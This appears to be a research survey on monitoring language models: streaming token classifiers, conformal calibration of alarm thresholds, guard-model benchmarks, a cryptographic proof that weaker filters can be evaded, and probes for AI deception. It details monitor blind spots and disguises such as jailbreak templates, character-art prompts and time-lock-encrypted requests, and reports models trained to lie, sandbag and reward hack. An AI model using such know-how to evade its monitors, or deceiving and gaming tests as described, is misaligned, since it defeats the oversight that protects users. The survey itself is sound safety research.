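Developers also try to give the monitor fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Anthropic's probe averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard raises a flag only if two tokens in a row look unsafe. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks only at the ends of sentences. If sentences average 25 tokens, a 500-token response gets 20 checks instead of 500. SentGuard still had an average false positive rate of 7.41% across five benchmarks, which would be far too high for a public chatbot.

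### Calibrating a threshold on whole responses

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the alarm threshold in a way that accounts for repeated checks. A verifier, which can be any model that scores the text so far, estimates the probability that the response is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score drops below the threshold λ, which stays the same throughout the response.

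To choose λ, the company collects n harmless responses that played no part in training the verifier. It runs the verifier over each one and records the lowest score at any step, since that score decides whether a given threshold would cause a false alarm. It then picks the highest λ for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of these responses that would set off an alarm and ε is the false-alarm limit. With 999 responses and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9, so λ goes at the tenth-lowest of the recorded scores.

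The added 1 stands for the next response. If that response comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all 1,000 are ordered by lowest score. It sets off a false alarm only if it ranks among the bottom ten, which has a probability of 10 / 1,000, or 1%. Because the ranking is of whole responses, this result holds however strongly the checks within a response are correlated.

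This method, conformal risk control, keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. An unlucky set of 999 responses could give a threshold with a true rate of 1.5%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share of possible calibration sets. For 95% confidence in the example, an exact calculation allows four false alarms among the 999 responses instead of nine, and the bound Schirmer and colleagues use is slightly stricter.

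Lower limits require more data. At 95% confidence, a formula in Gao gives a minimum of 59 harmless examples for a 5% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. A chatbot company can easily collect that many because nearly all of its traffic is harmless.

The guarantee doesn't cover detection. A verifier that gave random scores would stay within the false-alarm limit but catch hardly any harmful responses. In one of Gao's tests, an activation probe predicted whether an AI agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. A company can limit the miss rate by calibrating on harmful responses, but it then has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

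### A single threshold against sequential tests

A fixed threshold ignores the history of scores. Ten mildly suspicious scores in a row never set off an alarm if each is just above λ. *E-valuator* (2025) presents an alternative based on sequential hypothesis testing, a way of weighing evidence that arrives bit by bit. After each step, it computes the ratio

M_t = p_bad(s₁, …, s_t) / p_good(s₁, …, s_t),

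which compares how likely the scores so far would be in a bad response and in a good one. The monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/ε, so a 5% limit means waiting until the scores are 20 times as likely in a bad response. For good responses, the ratio averages 1 at every step. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however long the response is.

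The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step to estimate their ratio. Errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues found that the basic version exceeded its limit on Mistral 7B's solutions to maths problems when they set the limit at 5% or 10%. A second version avoids this by choosing its alarm level on held-out data.

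*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares the methods on wrong answers to maths problems and on harmful content. The maths verifier scored each step of a solution. For FineHarm, a set of single responses, the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to detect harm token by token. Llama Guard scored each of a set of red-teaming conversations after every turn. The paper reports these results for a false-alarm limit of 20%.

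| Test | Caught, threshold | Caught, e-valuator | Alarm point, threshold | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The alarm point is how far through the response or conversation the monitor raised the alarm, on average. It includes only the cases the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the harder cases can look faster than it is. This may explain much of the threshold's lead in the last row, where the threshold caught far fewer harmful conversations than E-valuator. E-valuator probably caught more because it could add up weak evidence over several turns.

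The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. Both methods did very well on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained on that dataset's token labels, and much worse with Llama Guard. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probability the writing model assigned to each of its tokens, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this caught around half of the wrong maths answers, compared with over 90% for the separate verifier.

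A chatbot that interrupted 20% of harmless responses would be unusable. The comparison only covers limits of 5% and above, so it doesn't show which rule works better at the 0.1% or less that a large product needs.

### When the traffic changes

The ranking argument holds only if new responses come from the same source as the calibration set. Schirmer and colleagues didn't test what happens under distribution shift, but *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a bound for a similar procedure:

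expected error rate ≤ ε + d.

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new traffic. Suppose a company calibrates its monitor to limit the false positive rate to 0.1%, then launches a product for chemists, whose questions make up 2% of the new traffic. If the rest of the traffic stays the same, d is at most 2%, and the false positive rate could rise to about 2.1%, or 21 times the limit, if the monitor flagged every response to a chemist.

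Measured failures are smaller but still serious. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the calibration and test sets held different tasks from the same benchmark. Two thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that if both sets of tasks followed the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time.

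Studies of systems that decide when to trust a model's answer show the same problem. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a new prompt that told the model to reason raised the error rate to 20.3%, above the 10% limit. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), conformal risk control with a 5% limit produced error rates of 5.4% and 14.6% on two deliberately shifted streams of maths problems.

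Recalibrating can restore the guarantee without retraining. After the prompt change, recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples brought the error rate down to 6.7%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies AI agents that use software tools, found that a fixed threshold exceeds its limit more often as the shift grows. It recommends measuring the shift regularly and recalibrating before the old threshold fails.

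Calibration works better for limiting false alarms than for limiting misses. A company can collect new harmless responses every day, but to limit misses it needs labelled harmful ones, which are rare. Attackers also look for prompts unlike those the company has already caught, so next month's attacks may have little in common with the calibration set.

### From one label per response to one per token

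Calibration can't make up for a verifier that judges unfinished text badly. To train a good verifier, developers need to know where the harm in each response begins, but most datasets have only one label per response. Anthropic's weighted loss uses these response-level labels directly, while other developers estimate a label for each token.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a Qwen3 language model with two small token-level classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. One head judges the prompt and the other labels each token of the response as safe, controversial or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream runs separately from the deployed model and processes each new token as it arrives. A guard model that writes its verdict would normally reread the response from the beginning at every check. If a company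 ran one after every 32 tokens of a 1,024-token response, it would process 16,896 response tokens in all, counting repeats.

To find where a training response turns harmful, the team cuts it off after each token and has several language models continue from there. The generative version of Qwen3Guard then classifies each completed response. If it labels at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut becomes a candidate for the start of the harm.

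This test alone would often place the start too early, because most continuations of an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" may be harmful even though the opening isn't. The team therefore also asks a large language model whether the text so far is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. The first token that passes both tests marks the start, and every later token gets the label of the whole response. The method takes a lot of compute, since a 500-token response would need 5,000 continuations at ten per token.

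On English responses, the eight-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.839 for the generative version of the same size. Human annotators also marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and the monitor's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. It did less well on responses that included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, detecting the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

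*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a classification head, which is a type of activation probe, to the last layer of the deployed model, so no second language model has to run. For a model with eight billion parameters, the head adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 milliseconds the model takes to write each token.

ShieldHead's labels change during training. At the start, every token has the label of its whole text. The training program also keeps a prototype for each class, a running average of the activations of tokens that the head most confidently calls safe or unsafe. It then updates each token's label y with

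y_new = σ·y_old + (1 − σ)·s,

where s measures how close the token's activations are to each prototype. As training goes on, σ falls from 0.98 to 0.5, so the prototypes gain influence. If the word "the" in a harmful response has activations much like those of safe text, its label gradually moves towards "safe".

Xuan and colleagues tested the token scores on 30 hand-labelled prompt-response pairs and report an F1 of 0.847. The head's accuracy was 78%. Because 65% of the tokens were unsafe, a classifier that called every token unsafe would have had an F1 of 0.786 and an accuracy of 65%.

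StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), learns to predict how harmful the likely continuations of a text are, instead of searching for a boundary. It can therefore stop a response before anything harmful appears, but it may also stop one that would have stayed harmless.

### SingProbe, an open probe for many models

In August 2026, the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group released SingProbe, an activation probe with versions for 29 openly available language models. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the probe combines activations from an early, a middle and a late layer. After each token, it scores the intent of the user's request, the safety of the response and the risk that the response contains made-up facts.

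SingProbe learns from whole-response labels with a variant of Anthropic's weighted loss. The team's concern was that a new probe's scores are nearly random, so a loss that favours high-scoring tokens can start by favouring the wrong ones. SingProbe gives token t the weight

v_t = exp(β·p_t/T) / Σ_s exp(β·p_s/T),

where p_t is the token's score and T is a constant. The factor β depends on how widely the scores vary. At first, when they are all similar, β is close to 0 and every token has about the same weight. As the probe learns to tell tokens apart, β rises towards 1 and the high-scoring tokens count for more.

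The team tested the idea by training versions of the probe with different losses on the same data and the same model, Ling-3.0-flash. The F1 scores are averaged over eight response benchmarks. The AUROC scores are for single tokens and are averaged over three datasets whose labels mark where the harm starts.

| Monitor | Response F1 | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, equal weights | 0.854 | 0.923 |
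| Probe, Anthropic's weighted loss | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| SingProbe | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict setting | 0.849 | 0.889 |

Weighting the tokens clearly helps the probe locate harm. The adaptive factor is almost no help in locating harm, though it may slightly improve the classification of whole responses.

Two of the three token-level datasets are versions of SingStreamBench. The team built it because most harmful responses in older datasets turn harmful almost at once, so a monitor can do well on them by reacting to the prompt. SingStreamBench includes refusals of harmful requests, responses that open and end harmlessly, and harmful answers that follow a disclaimer or some background. People checked the 210 examples in the core version.

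SingProbe increases the time to generate each token by 0.18% to 0.45%, depending on how many requests the server handles at once. If it also scores the prompt, the first token arrives about 1% to 2% later. It falsely flagged an average of 0.01% of responses on five collections of harmless tasks. But most of these tasks are school maths, programming exercises and general questions, so they contain few of the harmless cases that look harmful enough to cause false flags.

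SingProbe's scores also partly predict whether a response that is harmless so far will become unsafe. In one test, the model continued each of 500 harmless openings eight times. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe for the openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43% for those with the highest. A company could use such a score to decide when to run a second check, but stopping every response in the highest-scoring group would interrupt more harmless continuations than unsafe ones.

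### From text the model reads to text it writes

Developers usually train probes by having the model read finished responses, many of which other models wrote. In deployment, the probe scores text that the model is writing itself. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, not on who wrote it, so any loss of accuracy must come from differences in the text, which makes this another case of distribution shift.

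Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, tested the transfer with topics instead of harm. They trained small classifiers to label each token with one of seven business topics, such as law, finance or healthcare. For training, Google's Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters processed 7,000 complete synthetic conversations. The models then generated responses to 1,000 test prompts, and the classifiers labelled the tokens in those responses without further training.

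With well-chosen inputs, the classifiers assigned 90% to 98% of the tokens to a topic the prompt had asked about. Most used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few recognisable features. Classifiers that used raw activations transferred about as well in most cases.

Testing a classifier only on text that the model reads can hide a weakness. On the larger Gemma model, a classifier with poorly chosen features scored only 5 points of F1 below a better one when the model read the conversations. When the model wrote the text, the weaker classifier assigned a requested topic to 69% of tokens, compared with 94% for the better one.

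This measure of success is lenient. The conversations covered 2.65 of the seven topics on average, so random guessing would be right by this standard about 38% of the time. Nobody labelled the generated text token by token, so the experiment can't show whether a classifier detects a change of topic at the right place, which a safety monitor has to do to stop a response in time.

The results for harmful content are less encouraging. When the SingProbe team let the models write freely, the probe on Ling-3.0-flash had an average F1 of 0.645, ahead of three separate judges at 0.52 to 0.60. On the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, the probe scored 0.473 and came last, although its F1 on ready-made responses had been 0.851. Part of the drop comes from the low base rate of harmful responses. Without human labels, the team scored each detector against the majority vote of the other three, so the reference labels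 differed slightly between detectors.

How well a probe transfers probably depends on what it detects. Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, reports that probes for behaviour visible in the text transfer well, but probes for deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance are much more fragile when the subject matter changes. To predict such failures, the researchers recommend testing a probe on responses that the monitored model wrote in situations that gave it a reason to misbehave.

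## Whether a weak classifier can judge a stronger model

A monitor that runs on every exchange usually has far less computing power than the model it monitors, so the model might understand or write harmful content that the monitor can't recognise. Two papers from July 2025 give this worry some support. One describes a benchmark on which general language models detected harmful prompts better than specialised guardrails on the market, though tests from 2026 partly reverse that result. The other proves that, for some models, a filter with much less computing time than the model can't catch every harmful prompt, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

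### The BELLS benchmark

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used the BELLS benchmark to compare how well five specialised systems and six general language models detect misuse in prompts. The "bitter lesson" is the idea that general methods with a lot of compute tend to beat specialised ones. The team told each general model to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

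The five specialised systems have little in common. Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's LLM Guard look mainly for jailbreaks. Nvidia's NeMo is really a prompted classifier, because it sends the prompt to GPT-3.5, an older language model, with detailed instructions. The other two are Lakera Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit.

The data included 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones covered 11 categories, with 30 prompts in each. The team also made more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 4,165 had a harmful purpose. Most of these (3,557) wrapped a request in a story or a role. Another 548 changed the text, for example by reversing it, and a language model refined the remaining 60 by trial and error.

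The BELLS score is

S = ¼·D + ¼·J + ½·(1 − F),

where D is recall on plain harmful prompts, J is recall on harmful jailbreak prompts and F is the false positive rate on plain harmless prompts. J is a weighted average that gives the 60 refined attacks 11% of the weight instead of 1.4%. A system that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing.

| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Jailbreak prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Score |
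|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
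| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the paper's table. The order here matches the paper's results by category, in which LLM Guard catches almost no plain harmful prompts.

The general models took the top six places, but Mistral Large, NeMo and Lakera Guard are too close to rank with confidence. The large gaps are between the general models and the bottom three systems, two of which are jailbreak detectors. LLM Guard evidently responds to the form of a jailbreak rather than the request inside it. According to the team's blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, some specialised systems flagged any question in a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe. The score doesn't penalise this because F counts only plain harmless prompts.

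Llama Guard 4 offers a fairer comparison because Meta built it to classify harmful content. The team ran it only on plain prompts, where it caught about 63% of the harmful ones, fewer than any general model. Part of the difference may come from what each system counts as harmful. Llama Guard 4 caught 47% of requests in the "expert advice" category, while no general model caught more than 30%. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it made the first round of labels, though people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

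BELLS also penalizes false alarms lightly. A rise of one percentage point in F lowers the score only as much as a two-point drop in recall on one kind of attack. Grok 2 therefore outranks DeepSeek V3, although on 10 million harmless prompts it would raise about 720,000 false flags and DeepSeek V3 about 70,000. The harmless prompts in BELLS were also easy, such as a question about going to the movies.

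Commenters on the blog post raised similar concerns. One objected to the cost of having a model monitor itself on every exchange. Another asked for the recall at a very low false positive rate on real traffic, counting only harmful questions that the deployed model would answer. By that standard, a jailbreak detector can ignore plain harmful requests that the model reliably refuses.

However, the team found that a model's verdict on a prompt often conflicts with how it responds when it receives the same prompt as a user's request. The two conflicted for about 30% of prompts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half with Mistral Large. In these cases, the model either answered a prompt it had classified as harmful or refused one it had classified as benign. Self-monitoring in a fresh context can therefore catch requests that the same model would otherwise answer.

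### Later tests with newer guard models

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor from some of the same researchers, covers responses as well as prompts. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Its plain test had 1,400 prompts and 1,300 prompt-response pairs, with 300 harmless items in each set.

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
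|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

This reverses the 2025 result for plainly worded content. A guard model with 600 million parameters caught more harmful prompts than GPT-5.2 and far more than Llama Guard 4, which is twenty times its size. Within the Qwen3Guard family, the larger model missed about 30% fewer harmful prompts and 40% fewer harmful responses, but training and the choice of threshold mattered more than size. The table uses Qwen3Guard's strict setting, which counts "controversial" content as harmful. With the looser setting,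 the 8B version caught only 82.3% of harmful prompts.

The test is easy because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases and the harmful responses came from an uncensored model told to be as harmful as possible. With only 300 harmless examples, zero false flags is compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to 1.3%. The general models' scores also depend on how the question is worded. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on prompts by ten percentage points and lowered GPT-5.2's by four to eight.

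A small Mistral model used as a judge scored about 97% in the first run, but the researchers suspected that it was responding to the style of the synthetic prompts, which another Mistral model had written. After a model from outside the test paraphrased those prompts, the Mistral judge's score fell to 94%, while the other judges' scores barely changed. A judge may therefore score higher on synthetic prompts written by a related model than it would on text from real users.

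The ranking was different for jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreak prompts and flagged 15.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) caught about half of the attacks and flagged about 31% of the harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues conclude that general models are better at detecting disguised harmful intent.

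This doesn't show that a small classifier can't do the same. The team tested each specialised system only on its main purpose, so the five it ran on the jailbreak set were all jailbreak or prompt-injection detectors. It didn't test Qwen3Guard or the other guard models for harmful content on that set. Anthropic's fine-tuned Haiku classifiers, trained on disguised examples, had already outperformed a larger prompted Claude model at detecting jailbreaks.

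Newer or larger general models were not clearly better at catching attacks. Waibl and colleagues write that capability mostly lowers false alarms and not misses. But some of that may be greater caution, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To separate caution from skill, one can assume that a judge's underlying scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is then

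d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. By this measure, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model (68.3% recall, 9.7% false positives) separates the prompts better than its 3-billion one (74.4% and 29.3%), with a d′ of about 1.8 instead of 1.2. GPT-5.4 has about the same d′ as GPT-5.2, at 2.2 and 2.3, so it was mainly more cautious about raising a flag. These are rough figures because the recall and false positive rates average over slightly different datasets.

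Two other studies also found that specialised models can do well. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general language models flagged an average of 33% of harmless items and missed 18% of harmful ones. WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters, flagged 13% and missed 11%. ShieldGemma's nine-billion-parameter version flagged only 4% of harmless items but missed half of the harmful ones. These comparisons are with the average general model, not the best one, and some guard models had trained on data from the benchmarks. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small language models at JPMorgan to enforce rules specific to one application, such as staying on topic, and these models did better than prompted language models.

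### A proof about filters with less computing time

Benchmarks can show only how particular monitors perform on particular data. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used methods from cryptography to study whether any filter outside a model could make it safe. They published a revised version at ICLR (2026) as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

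The main theorem is about filters that read the prompt. Take any source of innocent prompts, provided that the prompts vary enough. The theorem states that there is a language model, and a way of producing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Both kinds of prompt set off such a filter almost equally often:

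recall on the hidden prompts ≈ false positive rate on the innocent ones.

If the filter flags 0.1% of innocent prompts, it catches only about 0.1% of the hidden harmful ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it raises both rates together.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle seals a message quickly, but nobody can open it without a set amount of computation. A harmful request can therefore be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Cryptographers have proposed several designs that they believe are secure, but nobody has proved that they are. The 2026 version also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

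The 2025 version includes two stronger variants, in which the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, they share a secret key, which requires only one-way functions. In the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to send it hidden messages, which requires public-key encryption. Both variants hold even for filters more powerful than the model, as long as the filters can't break the encryption.

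Ball and colleagues' theorem about responses is that, for any model, there is another that takes about as long to run and gives harmful responses that no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, and it also assumes time-lock puzzles. Harm here means harm that results when someone acts on a response, which neither the model nor the filter can check in advance. Their example is a business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain kinds of customers.

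The researchers acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if it can easily recognise harm in the text. The theorem applies to harm that nobody could detect from the text in reasonable time, so a larger monitor wouldn't help either. It doesn't imply that a small classifier will miss readable instructions for making a nerve agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in another framework, again assuming that neither side can consult the measure of harm.

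### Whether monitors should grow with the model

Ball and colleagues argue from the theorem about prompts that a company can't make a model safe with an external filter that uses much less compute than the model. They note that Llama Guard 4 is far smaller than models such as GPT-5. On this view, a company that makes its model more capable also has to spend more on monitoring. But if the filter is as capable as the model, the company could use the filter model instead, and it would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

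Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a related group exploited this gap in practice, getting harmful requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a much simpler disguise that used no real cryptography.

However, "less compute" in the theorem means less running time, not fewer parameters. Opening a time-lock puzzle takes many sequential steps, so more processors don't speed it up. A classifier that returns a score in one pass through 60 layers performs 60 sequential steps, however many parameters each layer has. A language model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs 600,000. Making the classifier wider wouldn't narrow this gap, but letting a small judge write out its reasoning would. A cascade in which a fast classifier decides which prompts go to a slower one doesn't solve the problem either, because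 the fast classifier would classify the hidden prompts as harmless.

One reply is that the proof describes the worst case. It shows that some model and some prompts defeat the filter, but it does not establish the filter's error rate on ordinary traffic. If 1% of harmful prompts are perfectly disguised, recall falls by at most one percentage point. Those prompts could still cause a large share of the damage, since the people best able to hide a request may also be the most capable of using the answer. The researchers also concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, though they argue that real models sometimes behave in unusual ways too.

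In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof applies to guardrails of any size, so it is not a reason to prefer a large monitor. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and planning for quick recovery, so that an attack takes more resources than attackers have.

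Another reply is that disguises can make the deployed model less useful, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Waibl and colleagues had a similar problem when translating harmful prompts into languages with little training data. They discarded 74 translations that still failed their quality check after five attempts, which they attribute to models being less capable in those languages.

This disadvantage may shrink as models improve. It is also smaller if the attacker hides only the request and the model answers in plain language, but then the harmful content is visible in the response, where an output classifier can look for it. To get past checks on both the request and the response, the attacker has to hide the answer too and then recover it accurately.

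Pictures made of typed characters were the hardest disguise to detect in BELLS-O, with a median recall of only 10% for general models. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the benchmark doesn't test whether any deployed model can follow such prompts. But the judges ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so a deployed model that reasons at length might decode a picture that the same model missed as a judge.

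The third reply applies to activation probes. The theorems cover filters that can't access the model's internals, so they don't rule out a classifier that reads activations. A linear probe may have only a few thousand parameters, but its input is the result of the large model's computation, so its parameter count greatly understates the computation behind its score.

It also matters when the probe reads those activations. If the model decodes a hidden request while writing its response, a probe that scores only the prompt finishes before the decoding starts. A probe that scores every token of the response, as Anthropic's does, could detect the request once the model has decoded it. Ball and colleagues don't discuss probes, and no theorem guarantees that a simple probe will find the relevant pattern. Google's selected probe, for example, missed far more automated attacks than a prompted Gemini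 2.5 Flash did.

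## Classifiers for deception and reward hacking

A person can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, and a classifier can learn from that person's labels. Other violations depend on facts that aren't in the text. "I don't know whether you are male or female" is honest from most models, but it is a lie if the model has already inferred the user's sex. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task, can also leave no sign in the text, because a program the model copied from memory looks the same as one it worked out.

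A text encoder gives identical texts identical scores, so it can't tell a lie from an honest statement with the same wording. An activation probe might be able to, because two models can have different activations while writing the same sentence. Probes have detected some lies of this kind, though many fail when the setting changes. For reward hacking in code, simple checks of the finished files have worked about as well as probes.

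### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Many later studies build on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the earlier paper's probe was trained. Each example opened with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers inserted the same simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's reply to both instructions. They left out the last five tokens so that the text broke off before it was clearly true or false. A logistic regression on the activations at one layer then learned to predict which instruction the model had received.

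The tests were more realistic. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses, it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of the averages for harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceed, which gives long responses more influence. If five of 100 harmless responses are very short and score high, their tokens barely affect the pool, and the threshold can end up below all five scores. Correcting the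 threshold reduced recall on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe therefore missed more than a quarter of the lies in that test. Averaging may explain some misses, because it dilutes a short lie in a long response. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, lists this among the weaknesses of such probes.

The recipe also did worse on another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, barely above chance. On lies the model told under pressure about facts it knew, the recipe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

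### What the labels record

The labels in this training data record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of cases in which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies in 10% of cases when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, the agreement is 75%, so a probe that identified the instruction perfectly would be wrong about lying a quarter of the time. If the model always obeys, the agreement is 100%, and the training data can't be used to tell whether the probe has learned to detect lies or instructions to lie. In the paper's experiments, which used a game, probes trained this way did not rank actual lies consistently.

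Gupta and colleagues tested two of the original probes on statements that were false or sounded deceptive but weren't meant to deceive anyone. In these tests, the model answered sarcastically, spoke as a medieval peasant, rehearsed an actor's lines or translated a deceptive sentence. The probes often flagged these harmless responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes may respond to the topic of deception.

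The wording of the instruction affects a probe's performance more than any other training choice. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the facts and the layer accounted for less than 3% each. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the results would be similar if each probe had learned the scenario its instruction set up.

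The paper recommends choosing a probe to match the kind of deception a company worries about. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers picked these probes after seeing the test results, which inflates the gain. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached only 0.721.

### Models trained to lie

A better test needs a model that lies without being told to. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed its user was female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The team kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

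For the probe built to the 2025 recipe, median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. At that accuracy, a probe that flagged 1% of honest answers would catch about 5% of the lies. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores could still somewhat distinguish lies from honest answers, but the old threshold was in the wrong place.

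A second probe read the model's activations after the researchers asked it, "did you lie in the last message?" Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the second probe scored 0.85 and the first was at chance. The first probe evidently couldn't detect this kind of lie, and fine-tuning seems to have caused the second probe's decline.

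A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies that the reasoning revealed. Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to avoid. To label a false statement as a lie, researchers must establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore contain only lies that some method already detects. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to get labels either. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of answers, depending on the behaviour.

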